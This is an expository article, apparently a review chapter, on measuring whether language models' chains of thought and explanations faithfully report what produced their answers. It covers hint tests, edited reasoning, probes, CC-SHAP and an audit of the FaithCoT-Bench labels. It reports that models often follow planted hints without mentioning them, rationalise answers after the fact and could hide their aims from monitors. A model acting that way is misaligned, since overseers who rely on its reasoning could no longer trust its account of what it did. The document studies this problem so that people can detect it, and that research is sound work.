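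No additional fact can undo a valid mathematical proof, but new evidence can overturn most everyday arguments. A strict checker would reject the inference that a review is positive because it praises the special effects, but it would also have to reject most reasonable arguments about films, diagnoses or loans. Readers of such arguments have to look for missing evidence as well as false steps, which may take as long as answering the question themselves.

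Verifying one answer does not verify the next. Even if Claude produced a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, its next proof would need its own check. People who check every answer can use an unreliable model safely, although they may waste a lot of time on its mistakes. Those who check only a few answers are relying on the model to be accurate on the rest.

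## Faithfulness: whether an explanation reports what produced the answer

Someone who can't check an answer may want to judge it by how the model reached it. An explanation can help with this only if it is faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as accurately representing the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither high ratings nor better decisions by users are evidence that an explanation is faithful. Their example is a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The content words look more convincing, so users accept more right answers and make better decisions. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

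### Three assumptions behind the tests

There is no standard way to write down a model's reasoning process or to compare it with another. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers' tests of faithfulness rely on three assumptions instead:

- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
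- The prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. If so, highlighted words can be a faithful explanation, and researchers can test them by deletion, as DeYoung and colleagues did.

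None of these assumptions fits language models well. One model may have memorised that 12 × 12 is 144 while another multiplies, so identical answers can come from different reasoning. The linearity assumption fails even for "not good", because the effect of "good" depends on "not".

The prediction assumption has two further problems. First, language models usually pick each word partly at random (sampling), so the same prompt can produce two different chains of thought and the same answer. Both chains could be accurate, because the model computed each answer from the chain that preceded it. Second, two prompts that mean the same thing to a person may lead a model to different answers, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar.

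Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every explanation simplifies, so every method will fail on some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness for a particular model, task or group of similar inputs. A single tick for a whole dataset, like XplainLLM's under "Model Match?", can't show how faithfulness varies across models, tasks or inputs.

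### Inserting a word

One way to test an explanation is to change the input and see whether the explanation reflects the change. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) does this with pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence, the model switched to "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color.

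Inserting the word "blue" changed the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it. The new explanation fails if it neither uses nor paraphrases any of the inserted words.

The researchers trained small models on the human explanations in e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, a dataset for identifying which of two sentences contradicts common sense. They tried several insertions for each test input. Depending on the type of model, they found at least one failure for 31% to 37% of inputs from e-SNLI, 49% to 59% from CoS-E and 43% to 52% from ComVE. Because the researchers were searching for failures, these figures don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall. But they support Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that training on human explanations doesn't guarantee faithful ones.

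A failure is strong evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but not proof, because the inserted word might change how the model treats the other words. A pass is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that repeated the whole input would mention every inserted word and so pass.

Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs from the reasons in a model's explanations and checked whether the model gave the same answer. In one example, a model had answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When given the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the first implies the second, so its stated reason wasn't enough to produce its original answer. This failure occurred in 8% to 10% of the e-SNLI cases and 23% to 40% of the ComVE cases.

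Outside researchers could run the word-insertion test on XplainLLM's method if they had the code. They would add a word that changes the answer, rerun the whole pipeline and check whether the new explanation mentions the added word.

### Planting a hint

A hint test is similar, but the inserted text points to a particular answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. A researcher adds the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and the model now answers C. The chain of thought passes if it attributes the choice at least partly to the professor's opinion, and fails if it argues for C on other grounds.

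Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, choose the hinted option at random from those the model did not pick originally. Like most researchers, they count only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option:

disclosure rate = switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the correct option in a prompt was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but they never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning.

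In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues (not the XplainLLM team) tested models trained to reason at length by adding six types of hint to questions from the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks. Some hints were a user's opinion or a visual pattern, and others involved information the model should not have used. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six types of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights. Chua and Evans (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*

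| Model | Disclosure rate | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Yanda Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | Yanda Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | Chua and Evans |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 7% | Chua and Evans |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% | Young |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% | Young |

DeepSeek-R1 has two quite different rates because the rate depends on the hints and on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Young found that three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that gave someone's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance would predict. The large gap between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is more informative because it comes from a single study.

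How often models appear to mention a hint also depends on which text researchers check. Using a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that the models suppress the information, although they may leave it out for brevity. A dataset that recorded only the final answers would miss most of the mentions.

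The kind of hint can make an even larger difference. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that reports one type of hint may therefore not report another, and even a model that reports every type could describe the rest of its reasoning inaccurately.

### Changing the chain of thought

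Because a chain of thought comes before the answer, researchers can also edit it and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In one question, 30% of a population owns a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the share of the population with at least four TVs, and it multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get the correct answer, 7.2%.

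The researchers made four kinds of change:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer. If the model already gives the same answer after one sentence, it probably didn't need the rest.
- They added a mistake and let the model continue. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It had clearly used the altered step.
- They replaced all the reasoning with dots. If the dots helped as much as the reasoning, the benefit might come from extra computation that the text doesn't describe.
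- They had a language model reword the reasoning. If accuracy fell, the original wording might have carried hidden information.

The dots didn't raise accuracy, and rewording barely changed it, so Lanham and colleagues found little sign of hidden computation or hidden messages. The effects of cutting the reasoning or adding mistakes depended on the task. Reasoning changed the final answer to over 60% of the algebra problems but under 10% of the school science questions. On seven of the eight benchmarks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could already answer more of the questions without it.

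Reasoning can influence an answer without improving it. On a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Yet cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more often on these questions than on any other benchmark except algebra.

If an edit doesn't change the answer, the edited text probably wasn't necessary. The text may still be accurate, since a model could determine its answer first and then describe its reasons correctly. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also point out in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that a capable model may ignore a planted mistake because it can already get the right answer. Users arguably want this behavior, but it makes the model fail the test.

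If editing the chain of thought changes the answer, the model was probably using that text, but the text may still leave out other influences. Barez and colleagues add that an edited chain may be so unlike the model's own writing that the model responds unpredictably.

These tests work only on reasoning that comes before an answer. XplainLLM's explanations are generated after the answers, so editing them could not change those answers.

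### Comparing what influenced the answer and the explanation

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduced CC-SHAP, a measure that works on both chains of thought and explanations given after the answer. It compares how much each word or word fragment of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

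The method first estimates each word's Shapley value. To do this, it hides many different combinations of input words and averages how much the word in question changes the probability of the output. It then divides the value φ_j of each word j by the total size of all the values:

r_j = φ_j / Σ_i |φ_i|

For an explanation, the method repeats this for every word the model writes and averages the results. This gives one list of contributions for the answer, C(P), and another for the explanation, C(E). The score is

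CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance between C(P) and C(E)

A score of 1 means that the two lists have the same proportions, and lower scores mean that they differ more, down to −1.

Suppose a model assesses a patient from three words: "elderly", "breathless" and "cholesterol". Their contributions to the answer are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their contributions to the explanation are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The score, which is the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions, is 0.38. The model relied mostly on age for its answer, but cholesterol influenced its explanation most.

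An unfaithful explanation can still score high, because the same words can contribute to the answer and the explanation in different ways. In the earlier example of two women on a bench, "old friends" could lead a model to the label through a shortcut and also lead it to write a sensible comparison of the sentences. Parcalabescu and Frank accept this. They argue that CC-SHAP and all the earlier tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together, which is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it.

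They were also the first to run the tests on the same models and data. The table gives the percentage of 100 e-SNLI examples that passed each test.

| Test | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Hint | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Reasoning cut short | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Reasoning replaced with dots | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Added mistake | 58% | 18% | 0% |
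| Reworded reasoning | 47% | 71% | 100% |

Llama-2-7b looks almost entirely unfaithful on one test and mostly faithful on others. GPT-2's results are easier to understand because it is a weak model that hardly responds to changes in its prompt. It therefore passes any test that rewards a stable answer and fails any test that rewards a changed one, so its scores don't measure how well it reports its reasons.

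Sampling adds more uncertainty. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests three times on one dataset, the results of the older tests varied widely because the models wrote different explanations each time. CC-SHAP scores were much more stable.

### Answers that a model has before it reasons

Another approach is to look inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these activations.

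Cox and colleagues recorded the activations of five small models just before they started to reason about yes-or-no questions. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations point in the direction w. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, along with its accuracy.

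| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe predicted the answers almost perfectly when reasoning added nothing to accuracy, and did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that models rely more on written reasoning for questions they can't answer without it.

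Cox and colleagues also added w to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model was writing. This often reversed the answer, more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. In one case, a model that had correctly rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw accepted it and wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the model drew a conclusion that didn't follow from it.

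However, the researchers changed the activations through to the final answer, so they may have pushed the model directly towards a particular answer word. The method rarely changed the answer in a model trained to reason at length.

A model's answer can still change even when a probe can predict it. On the anachronism task, where the probe was nearly perfect, replacing the reasoning with a misleading version reversed more than half of every model's answers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In its arithmetic experiments, the answer a model would give if interrupted usually became reliably correct only near the end of its reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe may detect the candidate answer the model is about to write rather than its final answer.

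Early signs of a decision also appear in reasoning models. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) tested whether probes could predict if a model would use an external tool, such as a search function. The probes were over 90% accurate before the model had written anything, but became significantly less accurate once it started reasoning.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, combined probes with hint tests. They compared each model's answers with and without a hint, and sorted its responses into three groups:

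- motivated: the model switched to the hinted answer
- resistant: the model kept its own answer
- aligned: the model chose the hinted answer either way

Readers often can't tell motivated responses from aligned ones by their reasoning. Both may support the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, but the model would have reached that answer without the hint only in the aligned case.

Mirtaheri and Belkin used only responses that didn't mention the hint to train probes that predict whether a response will be motivated before the model has written any of it. The AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82 for three small models. These early probes separated motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model that read the full reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. The models' activations therefore contained information about the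 source of an answer that GPT-5 nano did not detect in the text, though a stronger model might have detected more.

### The dispute over chain of thought

Barez and colleagues (first circulated in 2025, updated in November 2026) argue that these results rule out treating a chain of thought by itself as an explanation. Their argument has four main premises.

A faithful explanation should meet four conditions. Each step should be relevant, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer. The answer should depend on the stated steps and not on an unstated reason. The explanation should be complete enough to include every critical cause, but it need not include every internal computation. The steps should also be sound, meaning that they follow proper standards of reasoning.

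Barez and colleagues call these criteria jointly necessary, but they also say, more convincingly, that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly.

The second premise is that chains of thought often fail to meet these criteria. Besides the hint tests, Barez and colleagues cite cases of silent correction. For example, a model might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. They also cite research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Its activations showed that it partly relied on memorised patterns for numbers of about that size, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school. That example is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the model gave its description after the answer.

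The third premise explains why this happens. Language models process information through many components at once and can often reach the same answer by several routes. A chain of thought is a single sequence of words, so it can describe at most some of these routes. Barez and colleagues therefore doubt that larger models will solve the problem, although they acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from small ones.

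Their last premise is that researchers rely on chains of thought anyway. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from excerpts. In 217 of them, the method or safety argument depended on the reasoning accurately describing what the model had computed. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

Barez and colleagues reach a more moderate conclusion than their paper's title suggests. They say a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation without further tests, but can be useful as part of one. They also think it can help people monitor models for bad behaviour, which requires only some of the relevant information to appear in the text.

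Zaman and Srivastava, replying to the 2025 version, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a complicated process has to leave things out, so a chain of thought may describe some of the model's real reasons without mentioning the hint.

The first evidence comes from applying other tests to the responses that had failed a hint test. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with dots changed over 20% of the answers, so the model had been using the text. Another test trains a model to forget a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For one small Llama model, at least half of the responses that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

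They also generated 128 responses to each question to see whether the hint would eventually come up. If n responses follow the hint and c of them mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, this reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16. It hardly rose for the small models when the hint was in the question's formatting or metadata.

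This evidence is less persuasive. If only 10 of 100 responses mentioned the hint, the formula would give 84% for sixteen responses, but someone who read a single response would still have only a 10% chance of seeing the hint mentioned. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the flat results for other hints show that the rise isn't just due to repeated chances. But those results would also be nearly flat if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

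Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given the question x and the reasoning c. Adding the hint to the question gives x_h, and the reasoning that the model then writes is c_h. The average effects are

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by removing the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. For example, suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 0.10 originally, 0.30 with the hint and the original reasoning, and 0.45 with the new reasoning and no hint. The direct effect is 0.20 (0.30 − 0.10), and the indirect effect is 0.35 (0.45 − 0.10).

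When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every small model and dataset, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The hint changed the answer partly by changing the reasoning. When the metadata contained the hinted answer, the direct effect was usually larger, so the reasoning was closer to a justification written afterwards.

These results refute the idea that such reasoning never affects the answer. But someone reading the new reasoning would still not know that the professor's opinion led to it. By Barez and colleagues' criteria, the answer depends on the stated steps, but the account is incomplete. The two teams mainly disagree about whether to call that unfaithful. The omission matters either way to a doctor who needs to know whether a diagnosis came from the symptoms or from a colleague's guess in the notes.

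Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to judge whether a response mentioned the hint, but it missed 69% of the real mentions. They repeated the dots and forgetting tests using only responses that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

Some people object that the standard is too strict, since humans also invent reasons for their decisions. Barez and colleagues reply that people in important roles can face cross-examination and have to produce documents. They add that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts.

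### When models stop following hints

Hint tests also depend on models following the hints. Young tested 12 models on 498 questions, each with six types of hint, for 35,856 hinted questions. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29%, and the disclosure rates describe only those cases. If a better model followed 2% of hints, the 498 questions would yield about 10 cases for each type of hint. If it mentioned the hint in five of them, its true disclosure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

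Chance would also distort the results. Suppose a model samples its words and, when asked again, changes its answer on 6% of four-option questions, choosing each of the other three options equally often. It will then switch to the hinted option by chance on 2% of questions. If it also follows the hint on another 2%, about half of its switches to the hinted option have nothing to do with the hint. In those cases, reasoning that leaves out the hint is accurate, but the test counts it as a failure. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking each question many times with and without the hint.

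The remaining cases may not be typical either. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments, models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them much more often on commonsense questions. As models improve, the test may increasingly measure how they behave on questions they are unsure about. The disclosure rate could then differ between models because different questions are counted.

A model that ignores every hint has no disclosure rate. Under Parcalabescu and Frank's scoring, which counts an unchanged answer as a pass, it would get 100%, as GPT-2 did. Resistance to hints is useful, but we can't tell from it whether the model's explanations of its other answers are faithful.

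Harder questions or subtler hints might produce more cases, but researchers would still need the models to write out their reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

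## Human labels of faithfulness

Tests that plant hints, edit reasoning or probe activations require access to the model, but most people who want to judge an explanation have only the text. Shen and colleagues built FaithCoT-Bench to measure how well methods can tell whether a single chain of thought is faithful. They treat the two specialists' labels in FINE-CoT as the correct answers.

### How the specialists labelled reasoning

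The benchmark has 378 questions, with 100 each from LogiQA (logic), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and AQuA (algebra), and 78 biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the chains of thought.

The specialists were instructed to judge the reasoning, not whether the answer was correct. Reasoning with factual or logical errors could still be faithful if the model had reasoned that way. The specialists sorted unfaithful chains into two groups. About 42% were "post-hoc reasoning", which justifies an answer the model had already settled on, and about 58% were "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps don't really connect the question to the answer. Within these groups, they looked for eight signs. The most common were skipped steps (24%) and explanations that mostly argued for the chosen option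 (20%).

In one example, the model was asked "What's an ethnic group where people love dancing?" It chose an option about the Irish, but the correct option was that there is no ethnic group in which everyone loves dancing. The recorded reason for the unfaithful label is "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". The hedge is warranted because the text doesn't show when the model settled on its answer.

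The model was also asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep" and has kept that meaning, and correctly concluded that the word never stood for anything. The specialists labelled this answer unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion doesn't seem to contradict any earlier claim.

Each specialist first labelled every chain alone and recorded how confident they were. The specialists then discussed the cases where they disagreed or had low confidence. Finally, they checked each other's labels and discarded any cases they still couldn't resolve. Their final agreement (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the domain.

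### What agreement can establish

Cohen's kappa compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people each label 30 of 100 chains unfaithful and agree on 94. They would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the chains by chance, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.86.

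The published values measure agreement after discussion and after the specialists had dropped the hardest cases, so two people working separately would probably agree less. Even perfect independent agreement would not guarantee correct labels, because the formula uses no information about the model, and two people who apply the same rule to the same text can make the same mistake.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) includes a chain of thought that could mislead any reader. Llama-3.1-8B was asked how large a city of 78,000 people will be after growing by 5% a year for two years, and it wrongly answered "none of these". When the prompt also included "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure", the model calculated 81,900 for the first year and 85,995 for the second, and chose B, the correct option. Because the working is correct and doesn't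 mention the hint, two specialists who saw only that text would have good reason to call it faithful.

A reader can also make the opposite mistake and label an account unfaithful because it seems to skip a step. The model may have done two operations at once and written down only the result, in which case Zaman and Srivastava would call the account incomplete rather than unfaithful.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct ground truth for a model's internal reasoning, which they call "unobservable". They argue that unfaithful reasoning often leaves visible clues, such as gaps and reversals, which experts can recognise consistently. Users also have to judge individual explanations, and overall rates of unfaithfulness don't help them do this. Shen and colleagues present the labels as a practical substitute and plan to investigate whether the clues match what happens inside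 models. One of the papers they cite for such clues, by Barez and colleagues, recommends checking explanations with causal methods, such as changing a model's activations.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) directly tested how well people can infer a model's process from its text. They deleted single sentences from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on school mathematics problems, and recorded whether a later sentence changed when the model wrote it again. They then asked 80 people with university degrees which of four earlier sentences had affected the later one. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only about 40% of the time.

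One of the later sentences was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the same distance made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the question. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change what came next. The test is rather harsh on readers, because a model might phrase its next sentence differently without changing how it solves the problem. The participants also weren't specialists, and their task differed from the one in FaithCoT-Bench. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat agreement among readers as evidence about a model's process.

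### Wrong answers and unfaithful labels

Angdembay and colleagues audited FaithCoT-Bench (July 2026, revised August) and found that much of what detectors of unfaithful reasoning detect is whether the answer is right.

In the released data, 233 of the 340 chains labelled unfaithful (69%) ended in a wrong answer. A detector that used only whether each answer was wrong would have an AUROC of 0.696, higher than every automatic measure in the original audit. It isn't usable in practice because it needs the answer key.

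The released counts show where the figure comes from. For a signal with only two values, the AUROC is the average of two rates: how often it flags unfaithful chains and how often it clears faithful ones. Wrong answers account for 69% of the unfaithful chains, and right answers for 71% of the faithful ones, which average to 0.70. (The audit's figure comes from 633 chains by Llama and Qwen, for which the release had all the necessary scores.)

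There are at least two possible reasons for the connection. Models may invent more of their reasoning when they don't know the answer, or the specialists may have been more suspicious of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, despite their instructions. Angdembay and colleagues think the specialists could plausibly see which answers were correct. We can't tell from the labels alone how much each reason contributes.

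A similar problem had already appeared in comparisons between whole models. According to Angdembay and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) found that when unfaithfulness is scored by whether reasoning changes a model's answer, the scores largely track the model's accuracy.

The audit tested each detector separately on right and wrong answers to remove the effect of correctness. The table gives the AUROCs for identifying chains labelled unfaithful.

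| Signal | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Steps that earlier text doesn't support | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| How far back a step refers | 0.543 | 0.562 | 0.493 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

On wrong answers, only the LLM judge was detectably better than guessing, although the samples were too small to rule out an AUROC of up to about 0.6 for the other methods. Counting unsupported steps helped a little on right answers, but mostly because longer chains have more of them. Counting all the steps gave an AUROC of 0.620.

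### The step-removal score

The step-removal score was meant to be high for faithful reasoning, but the chains that the specialists labelled unfaithful tended to score higher. It starts from the idea that if a model used its reasoning, deleting a step should make it less sure of its answer. For answer a to question q, with reasoning C, the effect of deleting step cᵢ is

Δᵢ = p(a | q, C) − p(a | q, C∖cᵢ)

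where C∖cᵢ is the reasoning without that step. To obtain these probabilities, the method adds "The single best answer is option (" after the reasoning and reads off the probability that the model gives to each letter. The larger the effects across the steps, the more faithful the chain is supposed to be.

Suppose a model has really worked out the city's population and gives its answer a probability of 0.95. If we delete the calculation for the second year, the model can redo it from the question, so the probability falls only to 0.90 and Δ is 0.05. Now suppose a second model has written a justification for an answer someone suggested, but would have answered differently on its own. If we delete the same step, it may go back to its own answer, so the probability of the suggested answer falls from 0.95 to 0.40 and Δ is 0.55. The second model's reasoning would therefore score as much more faithful.

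The averages in the benchmark fit this explanation:

| Specialists' label | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.230 | 0.371 |
| Unfaithful | 0.405 | 0.397 |

Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.651 but would not make it a test of faithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues conclude that the score measures how tightly an answer is coupled to the text, and say researchers should not use it as ground truth for faithfulness without validating it against human labels. But human labels aren't observations of the model's reasons either, so a disagreement between the score and the labels can't show which is wrong.

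The audit therefore repeated the test without human labels. It compared correct solutions with chains in which a model had switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The score again did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But the correct solutions came from problems the models could solve without help, so deleting a step was likely to have little effect. The result therefore supports the explanation for the reversal more than it provides separate evidence about faithfulness.

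### LLM judges as detectors

Shen and colleagues found that an LLM judge matched the specialists better than most other methods. Its F1 score varied widely, from 41.6 out of 100 on Gemini's algebra answers to 79.2 on Llama's biology answers. On Gemini's biology answers, it scored 42.5, well below the 66.7 scored by a test that deletes steps.

Angdembay and colleagues added their own judge, GPT-4o-mini, in the August revision. It read the question, the options and the model's full response, and rated the reasoning from 0 (certainly faithful) to 100 (certainly unfaithful). They left the correct answer out of the prompt and told the judge that it was not rating correctness. Its overall AUROC was 0.782, and it was the only detector using a model's text or behaviour that outperformed a baseline based only on whether the answer was wrong.

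The judge's AUROC was much lower on wrong answers (0.679) than on right ones (0.830). On wrong answers, it also varied widely by subject, at 0.880 for algebra but only 0.604 for TruthfulQA. GPT-4o-mini probably solved some of the questions itself, since its ratings predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.684. Analyzing right and wrong answers separately reduces this problem, though Angdembay and colleagues note that it may not remove it completely. They used one judge and one prompt, so another combination might do better or worse.

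The judge's prompt and the specialists' instructions both describe unfaithful reasoning as justification after the fact, or as steps that don't support the answer. This helps explain the judge's success, since a model checking the same text for the same signs should often give the same label. The AUROC of 0.782 measures how well GPT-4o-mini reproduces the specialists' judgements, including any mistakes they made.

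Later detectors that examine activations have the same limitation:

- Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, compare a map of a model's internal computation with its written steps. They warn that LLM judges may confuse correctness, plausibility and faithfulness. But they train their own detector on the specialists' labels, and its accuracy of 69% to 78% is agreement with those labels.
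- Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, follow how activations change as a model writes. In their tests with Qwen3, an LLM judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful chains) of between 0.444 and 0.673 on the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench, where guessing would give 0.5. Their own method did better on all four, but they also took the specialists' labels as correct.

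A detector trained this way could predict very accurately what two specialists would write about a chain, but that accuracy would not show whether the specialists were right.

### Errors in the released data

The audit also found problems with the files. Each labelled chain has a code from 1 to 4 that records whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning was faithful. In the data, codes 1 and 2 are for wrong answers and codes 3 and 4 are for right ones. The documentation reversed these meanings until it was corrected in July 2026. Anyone who relied on it before then to study right and wrong answers separately would have swapped the two groups.

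Angdembay and colleagues confirmed the mistake by comparing the codes with the answers stored in the release. For example, of the 681 chains with code 3 and a readable answer, 679 were correct. The mistake was only in the description of the codes, so it does not mean that the specialists' labels or the benchmark's published results were wrong.

The number of chains in each category also differs between the paper and the May 2026 version used in the audit, and this second discrepancy is harder to resolve.

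| Category | Paper | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, faithful | 605 | 682 |
| Right answer, unfaithful | 185 | 107 |
| Wrong answer, faithful | 189 | 281 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful | 204 | 233 |
| Total | 1,183 | 1,303 |

The release has 120 more chains in total but 78 fewer unfaithful chains with a right answer, so at least 78 chains must have changed category or left the dataset. The earlier labels are not public, so nobody outside the team can tell which chains changed or repeat the audit on the old labels.

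The difference affects the main findings. In the paper, the specialists marked the reasoning as unfaithful for nearly a quarter of right answers, but in the release the share is about one in seven. Wrong answers account for 52% of unfaithful chains by the paper's counts and 69% in the release. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong would give an AUROC of about 0.64 by the paper's counts, instead of 0.70. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the 69% depends on the version. They think the gap in detector performance between right and wrong answers is more likely to hold, although they can't check that on the old labels either.

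The release also lacks the code that calculated the step-removal scores. Angdembay and colleagues wrote their own version from the description and tried it on 30 chains. Its scores correlated at 0.71 with the stored ones, so their version was similar to the original but not identical.

Outsiders could find these errors because Shen and colleagues had published the chains, answers, labels and scores. Someone else had already reported the reversed codes on the project's public issue tracker. A similar mistake in XplainLLM could be much harder to find because its project page had no download link.

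### Artificial examples of unfaithful reasoning

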